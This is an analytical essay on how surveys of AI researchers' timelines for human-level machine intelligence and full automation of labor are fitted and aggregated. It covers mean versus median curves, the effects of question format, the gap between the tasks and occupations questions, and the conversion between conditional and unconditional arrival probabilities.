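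In 2048, the HLMI curve is just above 50% and the FAOL curve is between 10% and 20%, so the halfway curve would be above 30%, while the median curve is at 20%. In 2103, the halfway curve would be below 65%, since HLMI has not reached 80% or FAOL 50%, while the median curve is at 80%. The halfway and median curves differ little in 2073. Straight lines between the published points put the halfway curve at about 47% that year, and the true figure is probably a little higher because the HLMI and FAOL curves flatten as they rise.

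Merging the questions accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. Switching to the median accounts for most of the narrowing, since the different fits have little effect on the combined curve. Merging alone could not produce the 80% date of 2103, which is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the mean.

Adamczewski also compared the mean and the median with everything else held fixed, for HLMI, FAOL and four individual occupations. In all six cases the median curve starts below the mean and later rises above it. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The median then depends on the few respondents between the clusters, so a small change in who answered could move it a long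 way. By 2200 the median is above the mean.

He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. He has moderate confidence in merging the questions, and argues for it partly from how readers use the survey. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI, the earlier one, and none gave only FAOL. A merged figure makes such selection harder, but it describes a milestone that no respondent was asked about, and it depends on weighting the two questions equally. Averaging also doesn't explain why such similar questions drew such different answers.

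### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Forecasters in other fields have debated the same choice, usually as one between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) showed that the two combined distributions always have the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives the lower variance.

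Two bell curves show why. Suppose one respondent's curve centers on 2040 and another's on 2070, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging the years gives a single bell curve centered on 2055, again with a standard deviation of 10 years. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps and a standard deviation of about 18 years. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, gives the general formula for averaged probabilities:

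variance of the combined curve = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Here the variance is 100 + 225 = 325, so the standard deviation is about 18 years. Under quantile averaging, the distance between the respondents does not affect the width. If the later respondent moved from 2070 to 2140, the combined curve would center on 2090 and still have a standard deviation of 10 years. Both respondents would then consider the combined curve's most likely dates almost impossible.

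Averaging forecasters' probabilities gives a wider distribution than averaging their quantiles, and the extra width can be a fault. If each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the average of their probabilities is too spread out. Lichtendahl and his co-authors tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters in the United States. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

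Cooke's evidence instead favors averaging probabilities. He examined 49 studies in which 530 experts gave distributions for quantities in their own fields, including 580 quantities whose true values were known. A statistical test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the 49 studies, and the averaged probabilities in only two. Only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed the same test individually. Averaging quantiles does not widen the combined distribution when experts disagree, so when most experts are overconfident, it leaves their overconfidence uncorrected.

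He does think quantile averaging is right for interpolation. If an expert has given one distribution for how widely a pollutant spreads 10 km downwind and another for 20 km, averaging their quantiles is a sensible way to estimate the spread at 15 km. But two researchers who disagree about the date of HLMI are making rival claims about a single event, and we have no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them.

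Taylor and Meng found that, for forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States, averaging probabilities scored 4.7% better than averaging quantiles when judged on the whole distribution, but 13.2% worse when judged on 95% intervals. The intervals from averaged quantiles tended to be too narrow, and those from averaged probabilities too wide. They propose a method between the two, which averages the curves along a slanted line and uses past results to choose the angle. They show that, for curves of the same symmetric shape and width, the best angle moves towards averaging probabilities as the forecasters become more overconfident.

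HLMI has not happened, so AI researchers' forecasts of it cannot be checked against outcomes, and the choice of how to combine their answers depends on a guess about how well calibrated they are. Cooke's data suggest that experts' ranges are usually too narrow, which favors the mean of probabilities. The opposite finding comes from economic forecasters, who make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and see how it turned out. ESPAI respondents have had no such practice with HLMI.

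The case for the median also depends on assumptions about the experts. Hora and colleagues found that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same new systems, so they are hardly independent, and nobody has shown that their dates for HLMI are well calibrated. On this evidence, the mean of probabilities is the better default, at least for the middle of the curve. The curve's far tail mostly reflects the sceptical minority, so reporting the share of respondents who remain doubtful is more useful there than reporting a date such as 2843.

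### Disagreement and sampling error

Grace and colleagues plot a 95% confidence band around their mean curve using the bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new sample at random from the actual respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the mean curve each time. The band shows how much the mean varies from sample to sample.

A band of this kind can be very narrow even when respondents disagree as much as possible. Suppose 1,714 people, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, give probabilities for 2060, with half saying 0% and half saying 100%. The mean is 50% and the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. The standard error of the mean is 50/√1,714, or about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 52%, even though no respondent gave an answer in that range.

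The real answers are very far apart, though less polarized than that. In the fixed-years format, the middle 70% of answers for the probability of HLMI within 40 years ran from 10% to 95%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the middle 70% of answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL ran from 20 to 200.

Adamczewski therefore replaces the confidence band with a shaded area that covers the middle half of the individual curves. In his merged analysis, that area runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He tried an area covering 95% of the curves, but it filled almost the whole graph. He is very confident in replacing the band, though he has doubts about the median. The replacement makes sense because a reader who sees only the narrow band around the mean could easily conclude that researchers broadly agree.

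Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions, since the merged pool includes people who were asked about different milestones and in different formats. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. The bootstrap band measures only sampling variation among the people who replied. It can't show how the mean would change if the researchers who ignored the invitation had answered, or if the analyst had combined the curves differently.

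## How the form of the question moves the curve

Fitting and averaging both assume that respondents' answers accurately reflect their beliefs. ESPAI includes an experiment that tests this assumption. The organizers randomly assign respondents to the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years format, and Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each person keeps the same format throughout, to reduce confusion. They also randomly assign respondents to answer about either HLMI or FAOL. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold similar views on average, so any large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions.

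AI Impacts lists these median answers for 2023:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

### Fixed probabilities against fixed years

For HLMI, switching from the fixed-probabilities format to the fixed-years format roughly doubles the wait for a given probability. The median answers put a 10% chance at 5 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 10 years in the fixed-years format, and a 50% chance at 20 and 40 years respectively. The remaining fixed-years answer roughly fits this pattern. A Weibull curve through the first two fixed-probabilities answers, with every wait doubled, gives a 24% chance within 20 years, compared with the fixed-years median of 30%.

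Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting and averaging, with a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and within 34 years in the fixed-years format. The headline year for 2023 was 2047, but it would have been about 2040 if everyone had answered in the fixed-probabilities format and about 2057 if everyone had answered in the fixed-years format.

This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The format didn't cause that shift, because both waves used both formats. Even the fixed-years group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years Grace and colleagues give for both formats combined in 2022.

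The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and a different team found it in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked when machines would collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In a regression that included respondents' demographics and survey features, the fixed-probabilities format shortened timelines by 57%, or a factor of about 2.3. No other variable in that model was a significant predictor.

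The effect is less clear for narrow, short-range milestones. In a sample of ten milestones from the 2016 wave that allowed a comparison at ten years, the fixed-years answers implied a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. If the format made no difference, the fixed-years answers would still imply a later date for at least five of the seven milestones whose dates differed about 23% of the time.

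One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number given in the question. A respondent in the fixed-years format may start with a low probability for ten years and then raise it too little for the later dates. In the fixed-probabilities format, the question gives 50% and 90%, and the respondent may simply pick round numbers of years that feel long enough. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less susceptible to anchoring, since they have more quantitative training.

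Anchoring on the dates can't fully explain the answers, though, because respondents clearly paid attention to the milestone too. For the same 20-year date, the median fixed-years answer was 50% for the automation of retail sales work, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Psychologists have compared similar formats using general-knowledge questions. People asked for a range that they are, say, 80% sure of usually make it too narrow. They tend to be less overconfident when the experimenter supplies a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer. But this doesn't explain the HLMI result. If the fixed-probabilities format only made people's ranges too narrow, their 10% date would be later than in the fixed-years format, but it is earlier. In both formats, the wait until the 50% date is also four times the wait until the 10% date. This research therefore gives some reason to prefer the fixed-years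 format for estimating the width of the curve, but it doesn't show which format puts the curve in the right place.

### A median that nobody gave

A single curve can pass close to both groups' FAOL answers, which seem to disagree even more but are for different dates. The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 70 years, and the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance at 50 years. The Weibull curve through the first two fixed-probabilities answers reaches 90% at almost exactly 100 years, which matches the third. It gives a 20% chance within 50 years, compared with 10% from the fixed-years group. At 20 years, the fixed-years group was slightly more optimistic, giving a 2% chance compared with the curve's 1%.

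We don't know how far apart the two groups' median dates are, because the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years and we have to extrapolate beyond that from the fitted curve. The choice between a Weibull and a log-normal curve alone moves the 50% point from 142 to 229 years.

Small changes in the answers also move this invented median a long way. Suppose the answer for 50 years stays at 10% and we change only the answer for 20 years:

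| Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years | 50% point of the Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 104 years |
| 2% | 10% | 142 years |
| 3% | 10% | 201 years |

Respondents would hardly notice the difference between 1% and 3% at 20 years, yet answering 3% nearly doubles the wait until the median. The effect is also backwards, since a higher chance of early arrival produces a later median. This happens because the curve's path in later years depends only on how steeply the probability rises between 20 and 50 years. A rise from 3% to 10% is shallower than a rise from 1% to 10%, so the curve takes much longer to reach 50%.

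The FAOL year published for the 2023 survey is 2116, which is 93 years after the survey and 43 years after the last date in the fixed-years questions. For respondents who were asked those questions, the average at that point depends heavily on the shape of the gamma curve. The combined curve hardly changes with other families of distributions, but we can't infer from this what these respondents would have said about 2116. Asking them for a probability at 100 years would be better than any change to the fitting method.

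### Tasks against occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both question formats and is larger than the gap between the formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median number of years until a 50% chance of arrival is 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance of arrival within 20 years is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

This is odd because, as Grace and colleagues point out, an occupation is naturally understood as a complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely connected with one of these. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, or are close to it. FAOL should then be at least about as likely as HLMI by any given year. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the group's answers are hard to reconcile.

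The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were more than 60 years apart in the first three waves and 56 years apart in the December 2024 wave. Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't say why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. Although the gap has narrowed in years, it has grown as a ratio. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2016 (120 years against 45) and 4.1 times at the end of 2024 (74 against 18).

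Anchoring on the supplied numbers can't explain this gap, because the questions about both milestones used the same probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) in one format and the same 10-year and 20-year dates in the other.

Respondents may have misinterpreted the question about occupations. The question includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which machines have actually taken over the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on methods for forecasting advanced AI, makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Respondents hurrying through a survey could make it too, and their FAOL dates would then include the decades they expect between invention and use. However, the HLMI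 question has the same instruction about feasibility, so this explanation works only if the word "labor" or "occupation" leads people to overlook it. Grace's team also tested the questions by asking people to say aloud what they thought each one meant, which should have caught the most common misreadings.

The earlier questions in the survey may also matter. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. FAOL can't arrive until every occupation is automatable, so anyone who has just put that occupation 80 years away has to put FAOL at least as far away to be consistent. The same logic applies to HLMI, since "every task" includes the hardest one, but HLMI respondents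 aren't asked to think of the hardest task first. They may instead picture a very capable system and estimate when that will arrive.

If this is the main cause, the FAOL answers are probably more considered, and many HLMI respondents would give later dates if they first spent a few minutes thinking about the hardest tasks. But thinking about one occupation that is hard to automate may also make the whole milestone seem more remote than it is. ESPAI can't separate the effects of the preparatory questions from those of the definition, because the two always come together. Giving half of the HLMI respondents the occupation questions first would be a simple test. The HLMI question also includes an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which the FAOL question lacks.

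A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers, ignoring any acceleration, and got a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because each answer concerns a single area. Machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level, which could be decades after the median area does.

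### Should one curve combine the formats?

ESPAI's published curves combine the two formats for each milestone. Adamczewski defends this by arguing that someone planning for AI needs a single distribution, and that scientists routinely average over things that differ in some respects. He adds that anyone who objects to his merged HLMI and FAOL curve because it combines different questions should also object to the survey's own headline figures, because they combine the two formats.

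The contrary view is that no single curve can represent opinion this unstable. Respondents may not have a date in mind until they are asked, and may form one from whatever the question offers. In that case, the 2047 date reflects a questionnaire in which half the forms supplied years and half supplied probabilities. If three-quarters of the forms had supplied years, the same researchers would have produced a later headline date. Grace and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording cause large changes in the answers, even the aggregate answer to a particular question is probably not an accurate guide.

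Surveying more people would reduce errors that differ from person to person, but not any error caused by the question's format, which everyone who answers in that format shares. Merging the formats removes this error only if one makes answers too early and the other makes them too late by a similar amount, and there is no evidence of that. The merged curve is still a reasonable choice for someone who needs one number and has no reason to favor either format. But it should be reported with the two separate years, 2040 and 2057, because the gap between them reflects uncertainty that the survey's confidence band leaves out.

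### Which format has forecast better?

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but ESPAI also asks about narrower milestones, and some of the dates respondents gave in 2016 have passed. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event has happened, 0 if it hasn't), averaged over all the milestones. Lower scores are better.

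An informal scoring of this kind in early 2023 used the fixed-probabilities answers and found that about as many milestones had been reached as the answers implied. The fixed-years answers were harder to use, because their nearest date was ten years ahead, in 2026. To score them in 2023, one has to interpolate, and the method matters. Suppose the answer was a 90% chance within ten years. A straight line from zero gives 63% after seven years. A constant yearly risk, which follows

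P(t) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)^(t/10),

gives 80%. If the milestone hasn't been reached by then, the penalty is 0.40 with the straight line and 0.64 with the constant risk, although the respondent's answer is the same. A comparison of the two formats could easily turn on this choice.

Anyone can now score the 2016 survey's ten-year answers without interpolation, because the survey ran from early May to late June of that year and the answers came due in mid-2026. Comparing both formats on the same milestones would give the most direct evidence available on which one forecasts better.

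Later surveys provide only weak evidence in favor of the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from the 2016 wave with the later waves and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 of them, which might suggest that the 2016 answers were too early. But respondents answer in years from the survey, so they can't easily give a date in the past. The survey also keeps tasks on the list whether or not the researchers think AI can already do them. A task that AI mastered in 2020 could therefore still get a date after 2023.

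Newer exercises in scoring forecasts cover more recent progress but don't compare the formats. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited the forecasters, mainly through X and its newsletter. The benchmarks in the table are standard sets of test problems for AI systems.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
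|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

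The group predicted two benchmarks well but was 20 points too low on Cybench. It did worse on effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of three.

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than ESPAI respondents do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it naive to trust such timelines because of the forecasters' benchmark record. In Epoch AI's results, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can also disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how relevant the benchmarks are to it.

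Accurate forecasts one year don't guarantee accurate forecasts the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the longest "80% time horizon" that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR, which measures these horizons, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

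### From short-range milestones to curves that run for decades

Correct forecasts of short-range milestones are evidence that forecasters understand current trends. Checking such forecasts can show whether a group is badly wrong about those trends and whether it is well calibrated over short periods. The results are much weaker evidence about the later part of a curve, where progress may depend on obstacles that no current benchmark measures.

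The FAOL curves are an extreme case. The Weibull and log-normal curves through the median fixed-years answers differ by less than half a percentage point throughout the first 50 years, but they reach 50% probability 87 years apart. Even a perfect record of events up to 2073 would give almost no reason to choose between them.

The two HLMI formats are easier to tell apart, but it would still take a long time. The fixed-years group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, while the Weibull curve through the fixed-probabilities answers gives 24%. Suppose someone thinks in 2023 that each format is equally likely to be the right one. Her probability for the fixed-years format should rise only to 54% if HLMI hasn't arrived by 2033, and fall to about 30% if it has.

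Scoring many narrow milestones would give an answer sooner, since each one adds a little evidence. If the fixed-probabilities format made forecasts too early by the same factor for every kind of milestone, a factor estimated from the narrow ones could correct the HLMI curve. The sample of ten milestones from 2016 gives some reason to doubt that the factor is the same, because the format effect was much less consistent there than it is for HLMI. The format that is more accurate for tasks a few years away might still be less accurate for a date 40 years away.

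## Converting between unconditional and conditional dates

Every curve fitted so far eventually rises to 100%, which is appropriate for a respondent who is certain that AI will arrive. If she has doubts, the years she names are points on the unconditional curve G. Many calculations assume that AI will arrive, so they need the conditional curve F. Converting G to F takes a single division, but analysts easily forget to do it.

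### The conversion rule

The two curves are linked by π, the probability that AI ever arrives:

G(t) = π × F(t).

Suppose a respondent names year t for the probability p. Then G(t) = p, and dividing by π gives

F(t) = p/π.

The unconditional p-quantile is the conditional quantile at p/π. If her π is 0.8 and she gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, her conditional probability of arrival by 2060 is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Conversely, the conditional q-quantile is the unconditional quantile at πq. Her conditional median is therefore the year in which G reaches 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, which is before 2060.

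If p is greater than π, there is no such year, since F can't exceed 1. If p equals π, F would have to reach 1, which a normal or gamma curve only approaches.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for diseases that some patients never suffer again. The "mixture cure model", as *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) gives it, is

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t).

Here S(t) is the probability that a patient has had no relapse by time t, p is the share of patients who are not cured, and S_u(t) is the same probability for those patients alone. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − S(t) = p × [1 − S_u(t)], which is G = πF with different symbols.

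Statisticians call a curve like G "improper" because it levels off below 100%. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) treats "never" as an infinite waiting time, and the probabilities add up to 100% once that outcome is included.

The medical analogy is limited because the arrival of AI is a single event. Doctors can estimate p, a share of patients, by following many patients for years, but π is a person's degree of belief.

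### What an ordinary fit assumes

Fitting a gamma, normal, log-normal or Weibull curve directly to someone's answers sets π to 1. *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) points out a similar problem in medicine, where standard survival models leave no room for cured patients and so implicitly assume that everyone will eventually have the event.

This assumption can be hard to notice, as ESPAI's handling of "never" shows. When a participant in the 2023 wave wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years. They add that the analysis was insensitive to this number.

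To see why, suppose we fit a gamma curve in this way to a respondent who gives the FHI medians for 10% and 50%, 2028 and 2050, but answers "never" for 90%. Her three points are 10% at 17 years, 50% at 39 years and 90% at 100 million years. No gamma curve comes close to all three. The least-squares curve passes through the first two and reaches 100% long before the third, where missing by 10 percentage points adds little to the squared error. It reaches 90% in 2086, within 75 years, even though she said she would never be 90% sure.

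Entering one million years instead of 100 million would produce the same curve. This is not evidence that "never" answers are unimportant, because entering any finite number means assuming that π is 1.

### The FHI answers with π at 0.9 and 0.6

In 2011, participants in an online discussion considered how quickly belief in AI should fade if AI fails to appear. One participant started with a 90% probability that AI is possible. For the distribution of arrival dates if AI is possible, the participant used a normal curve based on the FHI medians, with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of about 17 years. This is the same naive fit as in the earlier section on fitting curves.

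The participant then conceded a mistake in a footnote. FHI seemed to have asked for unconditional probabilities, so the conditional curve should pass through 0.1/0.9 in 2028 and 0.5/0.9 in 2050, and its mean could no longer be 2050. The participant thought this curve would be a bit harder to fit and did not fit it.

It takes only two equations. The levels are 11.1% and 55.6%. A normal curve reaches 11.1% at 1.2206 standard deviations below its mean and 55.6% at 0.1397 above it, so

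μ − 1.2206σ = 2028

μ + 0.1397σ = 2050.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.3603σ = 22, so σ is about 16.2 years. The mean is then 2050 − 0.1397 × 16.2, or about 2047.7. The naive fit had a mean of 2050 and a σ of 17.2 years.

The naive numbers also contradict the survey they came from. Multiplying that curve by 0.9 gives a 9% chance by 2028 and 45% by 2050, but the survey medians were 10% and 50%. The scaled curve doesn't reach 50% until 2052. The calculation accounts for the possibility of "never" twice, because respondents who followed the instructions had already allowed for it when they chose their years.

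An error of two years hardly matters in this field, but the error is much larger when π is 0.6. The levels become 16.7% and 83.3%. These are equally far from 50%, so the mean falls halfway between the two dates, in 2039, and the standard deviation is 11.4 years. The respondent gives AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but if she learned that it was certain to arrive eventually, her even-odds date would be 2039.

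| π | Mean of the conditional curve | Standard deviation | Unconditional 50% date without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2050.0 | 17.2 years | 2050 |
| 0.95 | 2048.9 | 16.7 years | 2051 |
| 0.9 | 2047.7 | 16.2 years | 2052 |
| 0.8 | 2045.2 | 15.0 years | 2055 |
| 0.7 | 2042.4 | 13.5 years | 2060 |
| 0.6 | 2039.0 | 11.4 years | 2067 |

The last column shows the result if an analyst fits the normal curve to the raw answers and then multiplies by π. When π is 0.6, the resulting curve reaches 50% about 17 years later than the respondent said.

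The lower π already is, the more a further drop moves the mean. Lowering π from 1 to 0.9 moves the mean by 2.3 years, while lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 moves it by 3.4. As π falls towards 0.5, the year she named for 50% moves towards the extreme upper end of her conditional curve, and the curve has to become very narrow to fit. At 0.5 or below, no normal curve fits.

### What a 90% date reveals about π

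FHI's median date of 2150 for a 90% chance sets only a lower limit on π, though the same participant took it as a sign that π was about 0.9. If G is 0.9 in 2150 and F can't exceed 1, then π is at least 0.9. The remaining 10% is split equally between arrival after 2150 and no arrival if π is 0.95, and is entirely arrival after 2150 if π is 1.

If the probability that AI ever arrives is exactly 0.9, all of the conditional probability falls by 2150. The respondent would then have to believe that if AI hasn't arrived by 2150, it never will. Someone might believe this, but giving 2150 as the 90% date is not evidence that they do.

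The normal curve makes 0.9 look better supported than it is. Multiplied by 0.9, the corrected curve passes through 10% in 2028 and 50% in 2050, and comes within a billionth of 90% by 2150, the third survey answer. The uncorrected normal curve missed that answer by 78 years. But the new curve already reaches 89.9% in 2097 and is almost flat afterwards, so it would have matched an answer of 2120 or 2500 just as well. Here π is a third adjustable parameter that compensates for the normal curve's tail being too short.

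The value of π depends on which family of curves is fitted. A log-normal curve, counted from 2011, passes through all three FHI medians if π is about 0.913. The Johnson, metalog and log-logistic curves in the earlier section pass through them with π equal to 1. These fits agree at every point the respondents were asked about, but the probability of "never" ranges from zero to 10%.

### Three meanings of "possible"

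The participant in the 2011 discussion called the 0.9 a probability that AI is possible. "Possible" could mean that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule AI out, that humans are capable of building it, or that someone actually builds it at some point. Each later meaning implies the earlier ones, so the probability can only stay the same or fall from the first meaning to the third.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts about a different milestone, computer systems capable of subjective experience, with separate questions about whether such systems are possible in principle and whether anyone will ever create one. On average, participants gave an 86.4% chance that they are possible in principle, but only a 70.7% chance that anyone will ever create one. Their reasons for the difference included an earlier catastrophe, regulation, and a deliberate decision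 not to create beings to whom humans would have obligations. One comment was that the question about possibility in principle didn't distinguish logical possibility from possibility under the actual laws of nature.

Participants also gave probabilities for particular years. Dividing the average answers by 86.4% or by 70.7% gives two different conditional curves:

| Created by | Outright | Given that it is possible in principle | Given that it is created at some time |
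|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25.5% | 30% | 36% |
| 2040 | 39.8% | 46% | 56% |
| 2050 | 48.8% | 56% | 69% |
| 2100 | 62.6% | 72% | 89% |
| Ever | 70.7% | 82% | 100% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives 50% dates of about 2054 unconditionally, 2044 if digital minds are possible in principle, and 2037 if they are ever created. An analyst who says only "conditional on its being possible" could mean either of these two conditions.

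The multiplication rule holds for both conditional columns. But the curve given possibility in principle levels off at 82%, so a normal or gamma curve, which rises to 100%, is the wrong shape for it. If F rises to 100%, the formula G = πF is exact only if π is the probability that the event happens at some time. The 2011 calculation needed that probability, and the probability that AI is possible will generally be too high to use in its place.

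At least one of Caviola and Saad's participants seems to have used the formula implicitly. They started from the probability that digital minds will ever arrive and set their answer for 2100 slightly lower, because digital minds would very probably have arrived by then if they were ever going to. In symbols, G(2100) = π × F(2100), with F(2100) just below 1.

π must also refer to the event whose date the survey asks for. FHI asked about the "development" of human-level machine intelligence, so there π is the probability that someone ever develops it. ESPAI asked when milestones would become feasible. For its narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues described a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, and told respondents to ignore whether the lab would choose to. For ESPAI, π should therefore be the probability that the milestone ever becomes feasible,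 which is at least as high as the probability that anyone ever achieves it. If the second probability is lower, dividing an ESPAI answer by it would make F too high, and could even push it above 100%.

The ambiguity appears within a single questionnaire by Sandberg and Bostrom. They allowed "never" as an answer to the first question. In the second, they asked which kind of organisation would be first to develop human-level machine intelligence and told participants to assume that "such a development is possible". That assumption is slightly too weak, because human-level machine intelligence could be possible and still never be developed, in which case no organisation would be first.

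### A panel that asks for the two parts separately

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer than ESPAI to asking for F directly. Its 2026 survey first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

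Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional 50% date is the conditional date for 62.5%, which a straight line puts around 2057. ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI is an unconditional date, so it belongs next to this 2057 and not next to the panel's headline year of 2050. (The milestones differ as well, so even that comparison is rough.)

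The 80% isn't quite π, because of the cutoff in 2100. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event* (2026) gives a version of the cure model with a fixed horizon H, which applies here. In this report's symbols, the conditional curve becomes G(t)/G(H), and everything after H counts as "never". The conditional date is then somewhat too early for anyone assuming only that AGI arrives eventually. If the panel would put another 10% on agreement after 2100, π is 0.9 and the conditional median moves from 2050 to about 2054.

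The 40% for 2050 is also an approximation of the group's view, because it comes from multiplying the medians of separate questions. The expert who gave the median probability of arrival may not be the one who gave the median date.

Averages do work exactly, provided the analyst divides at the right stage. Suppose one forecaster has a π of 0.9 and a conditional probability of 80% by 2060, and another has a π of 0.3 and a conditional probability of 20%. Their unconditional probabilities are 72% and 6%, with an average of 39%. Their average π is 0.6. The group's conditional probability is therefore 39/60, or 65%, although the simple average of 80% and 20% is 50%. In general,

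F_group(t) = Σ πᵢFᵢ(t) / Σ πᵢ,

so each person's conditional curve counts in proportion to that person's π. This makes sense if we treat the average as the view of someone who doesn't know which forecaster to trust. Learning that AI will arrive would be a reason to trust the first forecaster more. The averages from Caviola and Saad's survey already have this weighting built in, because the division came after the averaging.

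### Which curve to use

A bet on whether AI will exist by a certain year should use G. Suppose someone who shares the median expert's views is offered even odds that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree that AGI exists by 2050. The unconditional probability is 40%, so a $100 stake would lose $20 on average, even though the conditional probability of 50% might make the bet look fair. Most planning should also use G. A government deciding whether to train more radiologists, for example, has to allow for futures in which AI never arrives. F leaves those futures out, so using it would make the government too hesitant to train them.

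Evaluating some plans requires both π and G. Suppose a research programme will finish in 2050 and be useful only if AI arrives after that. The FHI medians give a 50% chance that AI won't have arrived by 2050, but that includes the chance that it never arrives. The probability that the programme will be useful is π − G(2050). With G(2050) at 50%, this is 40% if π is 0.9 but only 10% if π is 0.6.

If G leaves any probability for "never", the average wait is infinite, so an average date of arrival makes sense only for F. Anyone who quotes an expected year of arrival is therefore assuming that AI will arrive.

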